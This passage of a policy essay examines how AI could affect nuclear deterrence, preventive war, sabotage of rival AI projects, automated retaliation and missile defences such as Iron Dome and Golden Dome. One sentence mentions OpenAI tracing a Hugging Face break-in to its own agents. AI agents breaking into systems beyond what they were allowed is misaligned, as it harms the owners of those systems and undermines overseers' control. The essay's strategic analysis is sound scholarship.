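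How many surviving enemy weapons a government would accept is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that reducing the number that get through hardly matters. US policy has long assumed that it does matter, because losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. The academics are probably right about how a president would feel in peacetime. But a president who already expected a nuclear war would have good reason to prefer losing two cities to losing 20, so a partial ability to disarm an enemy is most dangerous in a crisis.

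### How a large AI lead might change the odds

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the obstacle to a disarming strike is mainly cost. The attacker would need far more satellites, drones and interceptors than any country can afford, but physics doesn't rule them out. In the paper's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles easily wins the spending contest. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 for one side only, that side would win instead.

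The example requires prices to fall a hundredfold, and just breaking even requires them to fall tenfold. Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing and materials. Pimpale argues that these costs also include a lot of office work, since a $100,000 instrument for steering satellites may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That seems right for some components, but it is weak evidence for a hundredfold saving on 100,000 interceptors in space, the number he proposes in his longer study.

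He expects the danger in the mid-2030s and thinks that only the United States or China could build all this. In his longer study, he estimates that building it would take two to five years after one of them gained a big enough lead in AI. An attack would be easiest without warning in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. If the two governments in the strait had already been fighting for a week, most of those weapons would be on the move. A surprise attack is therefore more of a threat to peace than to the control of a war that has already begun. But a state that feared such an attack might keep its forces on permanent alert, which could make a later war harder to control.

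More accurate missiles might also make leaders more willing to attack. They would allow much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. He may be right about the weapons, but the estimate holds only if the attack works, because the defender would not aim its surviving missiles to keep casualties low.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) are more concerned with the speed of research. They imagine AI speeding up research on detecting submarines tenfold from 2030, so that by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one made its first patrol, detection technology would be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service.

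This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. It assumes faster progress only in the search for submarines, though research on quieter submarines and better decoys might speed up just as much. The searcher would still have some advantage, because a navy can install new software in its sensors every month but can't redesign the hull of a submarine it has already built. However, the searcher would also have to put sensors across an ocean, which is much harder than finding a better detection method in a laboratory.

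The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two camps. It doubts that a strike on the weapons alone would work, but argues that a nuclear arsenal protects a country only for a time. A country with capable AI of its own can use that time to build new ways to retaliate, so China would probably be safe. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no AI industry, so its arsenal might survive while its economy fell too far behind to catch up. The smaller nuclear powers are the most vulnerable because they have fewer weapons and fewer ways to deliver them.

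The essay also describes how a leading state might get its way without attacking the arsenal. It could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, and use AI to persuade the other side's leaders that resistance was hopeless. The essay convincingly objects that nobody can reliably predict which demand will lead to war, because that may depend on a leader's pride or on domestic politics. A state that tried this could easily cause inadvertent escalation.

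Most of these disagreements depend on whether one side can advance faster than the other can adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that a very rapid improvement in AI could open dangerous "windows" in which a state might think it could disarm its rival. A better program for analysing satellite images could open such a window with almost no visible sign, whereas rivals would notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit and have years to respond. He still expects governments to move more slowly than the technology, and he notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. But the United States had few bombs for much of that period, so its restraint is only modest evidence of how a state would act if it could disarm its rival in an hour.

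If AI progresses gradually, the case that retaliation would survive is considerably stronger, because the defender's remedies are cheap and the attacker has to be almost perfect without a rehearsal. If only one country has a superintelligence, nobody can say much about whether retaliation would survive, because the arguments about loudspeakers and netting concern methods that people have already thought of. A much more intelligent system might find others, though it would still need time to build the equipment. The small nuclear powers have the most to fear in either case, and Horowitz's thesis suggests that they are also the most likely to automate dangerously.

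### Why the weaker side might attack first

The idea that a fast-moving technology could push states into war is older than today's AI. In his 1997 essay *Nanotechnology and International Security*, the physicist Mark Gubrud considered what would happen if advanced AI and self-copying factories let a country build weapons at enormous speed. He feared that a race for such factories would be unstable, because an early lead might become overwhelming before anyone could respond. The factories don't exist, but cheap interceptors play much the same part in Pimpale's argument.

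War destroys things both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway, and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's answer to AI. One of the main reasons they fight is a commitment problem, in which a state would gain from making a promise but can't convince its rival that it will keep its word.

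Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100 points. In a settlement, each gets a share equal to its chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 points by fighting. The weaker country has a 40% chance of winning today, so it settles for 40 points rather than fight for an expected 30. Now suppose its rival's AI will soon reduce that chance to 5%. The weaker country would then do better by attacking now, for an expected 30 points, than by waiting for a settlement that gives it 5.

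The rival would gladly promise the other government 40 points forever, because the rival would keep 60, and a war now would leave it with only 50. But once the rival is stronger, nothing will force it to keep the promise. Both governments know this, so they fight even though neither has misunderstood anything, and they end up with 80 points between them instead of 100.

If AI reduced the weaker country's chance only to 35%, the country would wait, because 35 points is better than 30. Pruet and colleagues similarly expect sudden jumps in AI to create a stronger incentive for preventive attack than gradual improvement. A gradual decline could cause the same loss over ten years, but the weaker country would have time to build more submarines or catch up in AI.

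Nuclear weapons make such a war much less attractive. If each side lost 40 points in the war instead of 10, attacking now would be worth nothing to the weaker country, and even 5 points would be better. The danger is that it might hope to fight a less destructive war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that a rival might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons against an AI project, expecting that both sides would want to keep the war limited. The paper addresses people who want the United States to race for superintelligence because it would give a decisive military advantage. If they are right about that advantage, China and Russia have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

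Mistaken beliefs could have the same effect. Cotton-Barratt points out that a state with a secret technological advantage can't demonstrate it without helping its rivals respond. A state with no such advantage may be unable to prove it has none. The weaker government in the strait might therefore attack to prevent a breakthrough that its rival was nowhere near making.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

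Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think this fear of a rival's AI could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, modelled on mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They believe AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that this is already roughly the situation.

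Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on data centres and deniable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables. Assassinations of researchers come next, then conventional missiles, then small nuclear weapons. The most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country. He thinks the milder attacks are much more likely.

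He breaks the argument into three steps, using China and the United States as the example. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. His figures are personal judgements, and raising each by 10 points would raise the result to 39%.

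That 25% is the chance that the whole sequence happens and ends with the United States backing down. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, so sabotage would fail to produce restraint in about two of every five attacks. Some of those failures would end in a standoff or a limited exchange, but a major war, if one happened, would come from these cases.

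One reason deterrence might fail is that there is no obvious line to defend. Schelling's players could agree on a river because the map had only one, but data centres grow a little every month, and AI gradually takes over more of the work of improving itself. Delaney notes that the United States could advance in small steps, none of which looked worth a war. He adds that vague threats can still deter, and that China could start with mild attacks to show its limits. This might work if the Americans recognised the attacks as a message. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a company whose training run had failed might need at least as long to work out whether China had sabotaged it.

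Sabotage would also be difficult to time. Early sabotage would look like unprovoked aggression, but waiting too long would make it useless because, as Pimpale points out, the rival would already have trained the systems that gave it the lead. China would need accurate knowledge of secret research to choose the right moment. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI might make major scientific discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders would see very little.

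Delaney lists steps for people who want MAIM to work: building data centres in remote places, away from important civilian and military infrastructure, and deliberately not giving them the strongest protection against hackers. A rival that can slow a project with a computer virus has less reason to use a missile. The reasoning is sound, but a government that followed it would leave its most valuable technology open to theft. The hackers could also include criminals, or states that wanted to copy the system, not just delay it.

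Ordinary nuclear deterrence requires a state to act only after it is attacked, whereas MAIM requires it to strike first, in peacetime, on the basis of a forecast. The state would also depend on its nuclear arsenal to keep the American response limited. The threat of sabotage is therefore least believable once the superintelligence it was meant to prevent has removed the state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

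### Letting a machine retaliate

A state that can't stop its rival's AI might try to guarantee that it would retaliate if attacked. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system for this called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Pimpale says it would pass launch authority to military officers and is reportedly still active.

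The second description better fits what former Soviet officials have said. By their accounts, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles. Those officers would decide whether to launch, but they would have almost no information except what the system gave them.

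Perimeter was meant to let Soviet leaders wait to see whether a warning was a false alarm instead of launching their missiles immediately. They could wait because they knew that retaliation would happen even if they died. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, which would make little sense if its main purpose was to frighten the Americans.

The signs of nuclear attack that a retaliation system checks for might not be independent, which would make a false trigger more likely. Suppose the system requires three signs, and each has a 1% chance of appearing falsely during a crisis. If they are independent, all three will appear falsely in one in a million crises. But a conventional bombing campaign could knock out the communication links and some of the sensors at the same time. If that left only one sign still needed, the chance of a false trigger would be one in 100. A rival with very good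 AI could also produce the signs deliberately, or make the system miss a real attack.

States might also want to automate retaliation to make their threats more believable. A rival may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over a small country, but fear can't stop a machine from launching. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) with survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants considered a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and was making nuclear threats. The results supported the idea that a threat to use an automated launch system can be more credible than one that leaves the decision to people, and can make the other side more willing to back down.

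A survey can't reproduce the fear and anger of a real crisis, and a real government would also ask whether the machine existed and whether its owner could secretly turn it off. Still, the result is worrying because it gives aggressive states, as well as frightened ones, a reason to automate.

A more effective threat could also cause more nuclear wars. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a threat under human control makes the rival back down 70% of the time, and that the leader carries it out in one in ten of the remaining cases. Nuclear war then follows in 3% of crises. If an automated threat works 90% of the time, but the machine always launches when the threat fails, nuclear war follows in 10% of crises. A leader who had won several confrontations with the automated threat might still conclude that it was keeping him safe.

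## Whether AI-run defences could prevent escalation

A country that could shoot down every incoming missile would not need automated retaliation. Fast sensors and software that reacts in seconds could stop attacks as they arrive. The victim would have little to avenge, the attacker would have wasted its weapons, and both governments would have time to talk. In the strait, if every ship could reliably destroy any approaching drone, each navy would lose some drones in a clash, but neither government would have to explain sailors' deaths to its public.

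### Drexler's case for overwhelming defence

Eric Drexler, a researcher at RAND Europe, makes perhaps the most ambitious version of this argument in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*. He expects advanced AI to let countries design and build complicated things, including sensors and interceptors, quickly and in enormous numbers. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides build on about the same scale. A country whose interceptors cost more than its rival's missiles could still be safe if it built ten interceptors for every missile and inspectors could confirm that the rival was not building more missiles in response.

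*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) uses a table of illustrative scores to explain why governments might choose this. Each pair lists this side's score first.

| | Rival seeks only defence | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **This side seeks only defence** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **This side seeks domination** | 100, −100 | Anywhere from −100 to 100 for each |

Drexler expects AI to make everybody so rich that taking a rival's share would add little, so he scores domination only slightly above mutual defence. He thinks governments race mainly because they assume that strong defence on both sides is impossible. He argues that they would choose it if they knew it was possible and trusted each other.

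The scores don't quite support this. If a race is worth zero on average, seeking domination is the better choice whatever the rival does. It scores 100 rather than 95 if the rival sticks to defence, and zero rather than −100 if the rival also seeks domination. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and knowing that defence works doesn't resolve it. Inspection could resolve it if it exposed a bid for domination early enough for the rival to start racing too. A cheat with a probability *d* of being caught would then expect a score of 100(1 − *d*), which is less than 95 whenever *d* is above 5%.

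That is a low bar, and it depends on Drexler's score of 95 for mutual defence. He concedes in a footnote that his scores "may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary". If a government valued mutual defence at 50, inspectors would have to catch at least half of all attempts. A government deciding whether to trust its rival would want an even higher detection rate, because it could lose everything to one undetected attempt.

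Timing is a bigger difficulty. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, expects verifiable defences to come last, after secure software, better inspection tools and a huge expansion of manufacturing. By then, the same factories could be producing missiles. He accepts that governments will probably keep competing until late in the process and hopes that growing uncertainty will push them to change course. Fear has sometimes had that effect, but it can come too late to prevent a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hot line and banned most nuclear tests in the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

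### Jervis's two tests

Drexler builds on Robert Jervis's 1978 explanation of why states that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. One state's precautions make its neighbours less secure, so they arm too, and the first state ends up no safer. Jervis called this the security dilemma and said that its severity depends on whether defence has the advantage over offence and whether rivals can tell defensive forces from offensive ones.

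If defence has the advantage and defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without frightening anybody. If neither is true, every precaution looks like preparation for an attack, and whoever strikes first gains. When defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, arming causes some alarm but not much danger. When offence has the advantage but the weapons look different, a peaceful state can show that it is not buying offensive weapons, and a rival that starts buying them gives some warning.

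AI-run defences do unevenly on these tests.

| Defence | Does defence have the advantage? | Can a rival tell it from offence? |
|---|---|---|
| Guns and missiles protecting a ship | Against a few missiles, but a large salvo can exhaust them | The gun, yes; the ship can also attack |
| National missile shield | Possibly against ten warheads, not against hundreds | Poorly, because it can also stop retaliation |
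| Drone wall along a border | Increasingly, if interceptors stay cheap | Fairly well, if the interceptors have a short range |
| Cyber defence | Unclear | Repairing one's own software, yes; breaking into an attacker's network, no |

A defence can work and still cost far more than the attack. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026), Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that warships in the Red Sea shot down hundreds of drones launched by Yemen's Houthis, with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the drones. It is also hard to tell whether a ship is armed for defence or attack, because an American destroyer can carry Tomahawk cruise missiles in the same launch tubes as its interceptors, and nobody can tell from outside what is in a closed tube. Russia has long complained that American missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland could also hold Tomahawks, which the United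 States denies.

A drone wall is a belt of sensors, jammers and interceptors along a border. The European Commission backed one in 2025 after Russian drones flew into Poland. The costs may favour the defender, since Ukraine destroys some Russian attack drones with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, much less than the drones they hit. An interceptor with a range of only 20 kilometres isn't much use in an invasion, although a crew could still aim it at a truck across the border.

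Cyber defence is harder to judge. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the usual reason for pessimism: a defender has to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. But a defender can fix a flaw permanently, and can use AI to search its own code for flaws before an enemy sees it. Drexler expects software with mathematically proven security to be one of the first benefits of advanced AI. If he is right, such software would be the least threatening defence, since securing one country's computers doesn't endanger another's.

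Passing both tests wouldn't make rivals trust each other, though. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage makes reassurance harder. When defences are the best thing to buy, aggressive states buy them too, so a peaceful government can't prove it is peaceful by buying them and has to make a large concession instead.

### How many warheads get through

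Missile shields usually have several layers, each with a chance to stop what the previous one missed. Suppose a shield has three independent layers that each stop 80% of the warheads reaching them. The share that gets through is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If an enemy fires 500 warheads, four get through on average.

Four nuclear warheads could kill millions of people, so whether this counts as a good shield depends on the size of the attack.

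| Each layer stops | Share that gets through | Chance of stopping all 10 warheads | Chance of stopping all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8% | 92% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 99% | 61% |
| 95% | 0.0125% | 99.9% | 94% |

AI might well improve each layer of a missile defence by telling warheads from decoys or assigning interceptors to targets. Modest gains matter a lot because they multiply across layers. With three layers, raising each one's interception rate from 80% to 90% cuts the number of warheads that get through to an eighth.

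That multiplication works only if the layers fail independently, and AI could easily make them fail together. Suppose all three layers use the same program to identify warheads, and it mistakes 10% of them for decoys. No layer shoots at those 50 warheads, so they all get through, along with about four of the other 450. The shield now lets through 54 warheads instead of four, even though every interceptor works as well as before.

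### Cheap and expensive false alarms

A defence can also shoot at things that aren't there. Suppose a sensor checks the sky once a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time. It would raise a false alarm about every 12 days, and a hundred such sensors would raise one about every three hours.

A defence that relies on a single sensor raises about 31 false alarms a year. Each one wastes some ammunition if the defence fires only at the supposed object, but starts an unprovoked attack if it also strikes the place the object seemed to come from. Waiting for two sensors to agree in the same second would reduce the rate to one false alarm in about 32,000 years if their errors were independent, but sun glint or a flock of birds could trigger both at once. So a navy could sensibly let machines shoot down whatever is coming at a ship and require a person's approval to fire at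 anything else.

Even the first half of that rule carries little risk only when no other aircraft are nearby, as the *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries in Iraq showed. But the automatic defences on ships have a reassuring record overall. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can find, track and shoot at a missile in its last mile or so without human action. The Aegis system can do the same at longer range with missiles of its own when it is in an automatic mode.

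Phalanx has sometimes fired at the wrong targets. In 1991, during the Gulf War, the gun on one American ship fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the crew ejected safely. Leaving the gun on standby can be worse. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* while its Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to destroy a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship.

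None of these errors started a fight, partly because the gun has a short range and the victims were friendly forces. Crews also generally switch on the automatic modes only when they expect an attack, so the gun has run automatically for only a small part of its four decades in service.

### Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome, its defence against short-range rockets, in combat since 2011. Its software predicts where each rocket will land, and the system saves interceptors by not firing at those heading for open ground. Israel says Iron Dome stops about 90% of the rockets it engages. Theodore Postol, an American physicist who studied videos of interceptions in 2012, thought the true figure was much lower. However, low casualties in Israel suggest the system works at least fairly well.

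People who think Iron Dome restrains Israel compare November 2012 with the war of 2008–09. Israel invaded Gaza in the earlier war, before it had Iron Dome. In 2012, militants in Gaza fired about 1,500 rockets in eight days, and Israel massed troops at the border but did not send them in. Because few Israelis were dying, the government could accept a ceasefire without looking weak.

Critics reply that the same protection lets fighting go on. A government whose cities are mostly safe feels less pressure to make peace or address the causes of the rocket fire. In 2014, when Israel had more Iron Dome batteries than in 2012, the fighting lasted 50 days, Israel invaded, and more than 2,100 Palestinians died. But in 2021 the two sides fought for 11 days without an invasion.

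These few wars can't settle the dispute, because they differed in much more than the quality of Israel's defences. In the optimists' favour, the 2014 war doesn't show that interception failed to restrain anybody, because Israel invaded largely to destroy tunnels, which Iron Dome can't stop. The war also shows that an enemy will look for a way around a good defence. On 7 October 2023 Hamas fired thousands of rockets, but the fighters it sent through the border fence killed most of the roughly 1,200 people who died that day.

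Both sides of the argument may be right, because interception can make each round of fighting less likely to escalate but another round more likely to happen. Drones seem to have a similar effect.

### Israel and Iran

The best evidence that interception can stop escalation comes from April 2024. After Israel bombed an Iranian consular building in Damascus and killed two Iranian generals, Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel on the night of 13 April. Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan shot down nearly all of them. A few ballistic missiles hit an air base, and falling debris badly injured a young girl. President Biden urged Israel's prime minister to "take the win". Six days later Israel attacked an air-defence radar near Isfahan, Iran played down the damage, and the exchange ended.

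Israel probably would not have stopped there if the missiles had killed several hundred people. But other factors also helped prevent escalation. Interception was easier because Iran had made its intention to attack obvious and its drones took hours to arrive. American officials later told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed by themselves. Israel's most important ally was also pressing it to stop.

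Iran attacked again on 1 October 2024, firing about 180 ballistic missiles with much less warning than in April. Dozens landed on or near an Israeli air base, and the attack killed one person, a Palestinian in the West Bank. Israel's reply was considerably larger than in April, with strikes on air defences and missile factories across Iran. The number of deaths can't explain the larger response. A second attack in six months looked like a pattern, and by then Israel also had less to fear from Iran's allies.

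In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, beginning a 12-day war in which Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and killed about 30 people in Israel. The United States reportedly used over 100 of its THAAD interceptors, which hit ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. That was perhaps a quarter of its stock.

Running short of interceptors creates pressure to escalate. A navy that has 300 interceptors and fires two at each missile has none left after 150 missiles. Its commanders will want to destroy the enemy's launchers well before then, and Israel spent much of the war destroying launchers. A limited stock of interceptors gives diplomats time to negotiate, but it also pushes the military to attack before the stock runs out.

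The war also produced a second case like April 2024. After American bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites, Iran gave warning and then fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Defenders shot down all but one or two, and nobody was hurt. President Trump thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire began the next day. In both cases, interception let a government that already wanted to stop do so without ignoring deaths among its own people. But good missile defences did not restrain Israel in June 2025, when it wanted to attack, and may even have made that decision easier.

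### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build a missile shield like Israel's for a much larger country. President Trump ordered it in January 2025 and wanted it to stop every kind of missile attack, including one by Russia or China. The plan now starts with a more modest goal. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation". This stage is due by 2028 and would mostly connect equipment that the military already has. A second stage, due in 2035, would add lasers and other technology that isn't ready.

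Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the first stage of Golden Dome could be the current long-range interceptors in Alaska with a few changes, plus some extra batteries to protect Washington and the nuclear command. The United States has 44 of these interceptors, including a few in California, and they have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests. If failures were independent, firing four interceptors at each warhead would stop about 96% of warheads, but 11 warheads would use up the whole stock.

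Using a shield to protect leaders is fairly stabilising. A president who expects to survive the first few minutes of an attack has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, and a few interceptors around Washington wouldn't save American cities from Russian retaliation. But Moscow and Beijing have to plan for 2035 as well as 2028, and the first stage would provide the sensors and command network for the second.

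Nobody knows whether the second stage will happen. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system meeting Trump's original order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The most contentious part is a network of interceptors in orbit, which no country has deployed. The CBO thinks this alone could cost more than $700 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. The Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write the interceptors' control software, reportedly because of poor results in early tests. Guetlein has said he will abandon the interceptors if they cost too much.

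Officials want AI to help run the system but have said little about how. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) quotes the programme's deputy director as saying the command network "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but the programme has released few details. In La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, Major General Mark Piper, deputy director of operations at the North American air-defence command, NORAD, calls for an automated network that responds in milliseconds. Guetlein describes a more gradual approach, in which the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more automated as the threat speeds up.

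Gopalaswamy and Dant, who strongly support Golden Dome, point out that this doesn't settle who decides that the threat has sped up, or what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. An enemy might use a few suspicious launches to push the system into automatic mode just before deceiving it. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel has done with its air-raid warnings, which go out within seconds without human approval. Israel can automate those warnings at little risk because a false alarm only sends people to shelters unnecessarily.

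Interceptors in orbit might not shoot only at incoming weapons. They have to hit a long-range missile during the three to five minutes when its engines are burning. At that point it is still over or near the country that launched it, and nobody can be sure where it is going. An apparent attack could be a satellite launch, a test, or a rocket carrying astronauts. Shooting it down by mistake could kill people and look like an attack.

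### A shield on one side

Critics of missile defence worry most about how a shield would combine with a first strike, because a shield that is almost useless against a full attack could be quite useful against a weakened retaliation. The three-layer shield in the earlier example has only a 2% chance of stopping all 500 warheads. If its owner first destroyed 90% of the enemy's weapons on the ground and the enemy fired back with the remaining 50, the shield would have a 67% chance of stopping every one.

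A rival that can do this arithmetic will be alarmed even by a shield that doesn't work very well. It need only believe that a future US president might be tempted to strike first in a crisis, even if the United States has no plan to do so now. A national shield fails Jervis's second test because its purpose depends on what other weapons its owner has. The same interceptors would be much less threatening if their owner had no missiles that could destroy an enemy's arsenal.

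The rival's fear is greatest before the shield is finished. If it expects to lose its ability to retaliate in 2035, it may prefer a confrontation in 2033, just as a country might attack early if it expects a big jump in its rival's AI. It could start with a step short of nuclear war, such as disabling the first interceptors in orbit. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) gives a more general reason to worry about the transition. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a big advantage and worst when the balance is somewhere in the middle. Moving from easy attack towards easy defence could therefore make things worse at first.

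It is somewhat reassuring that the Soviet Union did not attack in 1983, when President Reagan announced his Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield to be based partly in space. Rivals have usually responded to missile defences by improving their missiles. In the 1960s the United States began developing missiles with several warheads each, partly to overwhelm the defences around Moscow. In 2018 President Putin presented a hypersonic glider, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo, and said that American missile defence had made them necessary. Congress's research service asked in a November 2026 report how Russia and China would respond this time, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

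Adaptation makes a preventive war less likely, because a country that can restore its deterrent by building decoys has no reason to start a war over a shield. It also makes the shield less likely to work. But some adaptations make war harder to control. A torpedo that takes days to cross an ocean is hard to recall, and a country that fears for its missiles may keep them on higher alert.

AI could help both sides adapt faster. An attacker could test thousands of tactics against a simulation of the shield, and the defender could do the same and send out new software overnight. Drexler would add that a country with enough factories could build more interceptors than anybody could overwhelm. But the enemy would have similar factories, so his proposal needs the inspections as much as the AI. Without the inspections, both sides could end up with far more weapons and interceptors.

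Leaders' beliefs about the balance between attack and defence also matter, whether or not they are accurate. Van Evera, an American political scientist, argues that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and that leaders have often thought it was easy when it wasn't. A government that overrates its own AI could attack a country whose defences are strong enough to stop it.

### Sharing a shield or opening it to inspection

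Both superpowers saw the appeal of sharing defences long ago. Reagan repeatedly offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share dairy equipment. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging missile warnings. This was much easier than running weapons together, but the centre never opened.

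Inspection would be somewhat less demanding than joint control. It would work best on physical limits, because hardware takes longer to change than software. If an interceptor carries too little fuel to reach the other side's ports, a software update won't change that. In early 2022 the United States offered to let Russia check that US bases in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk missiles, in return for similar access to two Russian bases. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, so the idea was never tested.

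The rules in the software are harder to inspect. A rival would want to know that the system can't fire at launchers or satellites without human approval. But an inspector who learned how the software tells warheads from decoys would also learn how to build a better decoy. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler suggests tools for revealing some facts while hiding others, such as automatic redaction and limits on what inspectors can ask and how often. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a secure AI system that both sides could trust with secrets, which might read the code and report only whether it contained the forbidden options. Both governments would have to trust that system, and each would need proof that the code the system read was the code running on the interceptors.

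The two sides would also have to build their defences at about the same pace, so that neither had a few years of protection while the other had none. This is difficult when one is richer or better at AI. The United States would have to delay its own defences or pay for part of its rival's, and Congress seems unlikely to vote for either.

Joint control also raises the question of who can veto an interception. If either partner can, the shield is useless against an attack by the other, but if neither can, both have handed the decision to a machine or a third party. A shared system therefore makes most sense against threats that both want to stop, such as a missile from a third country or one launched by accident. When India's cruise missile flew into Pakistan in 2022, both governments would presumably have wanted it shot down. A few jointly run interceptors along that border could shoot down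 a single stray missile but would be far too few to block either country's retaliation.

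## Whether rivals could agree limits and keep to them

Most rivals share an interest in preventing a war that neither chose. To do so, they can put limits in their own weapons or agree limits with each other. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said around the time of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Treaties do move more slowly than the technology, but a navy can add a limit to its drones' software in an afternoon. It can also remove that limit just as quickly.

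### Limits inside the weapon

| Limit | What it costs in combat | Can the enemy see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks only in a set area, for a set time | The enemy can retreat over the line or wait | Partly, by watching where the drones stop |
| A cap on how much the drones may fire without a person's approval | A weaker answer to a large attack | Only by provoking the drones |
| The drone stops attacking if it loses contact | Jamming ends the attack | Yes, by jamming |
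| Nuclear and conventional forces use separate systems | More equipment and staff, and less shared information | Satellites and bases, partly; computer networks, no |

A cap on the number of shots per answer would do the most against a flash war. If two systems answer each other's last act at 1.2 times its strength every 10 seconds, and the first act is a single shot, the next 30 answers add up to about 1,400 shots. With a cap of five shots per answer, the total is about 130. The cap can limit the exchange even if only one side keeps to it, because an enemy that answers five shots at 1.2 times their strength never fires more than six.

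This works only if the enemy responds in proportion. An enemy that wants to win could send 50 drones at once, so a sensible cap would exempt purely defensive fire. The navy would also want to keep the cap secret so that an enemy couldn't work out how large an attack to send, but then the cap couldn't reassure anybody.

A rule that drones must stop when they lose contact raises the same difficulty. The enemy can jam the drones to confirm that they stop, but it could also defeat them that way.

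Separating nuclear from conventional satellites is different, because an enemy that knows which satellites serve only nuclear forces gains little from that knowledge in a conventional war and can avoid attacking them. The United States seems to be moving the other way. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. He quotes the commander of American nuclear forces in 2024 on the potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

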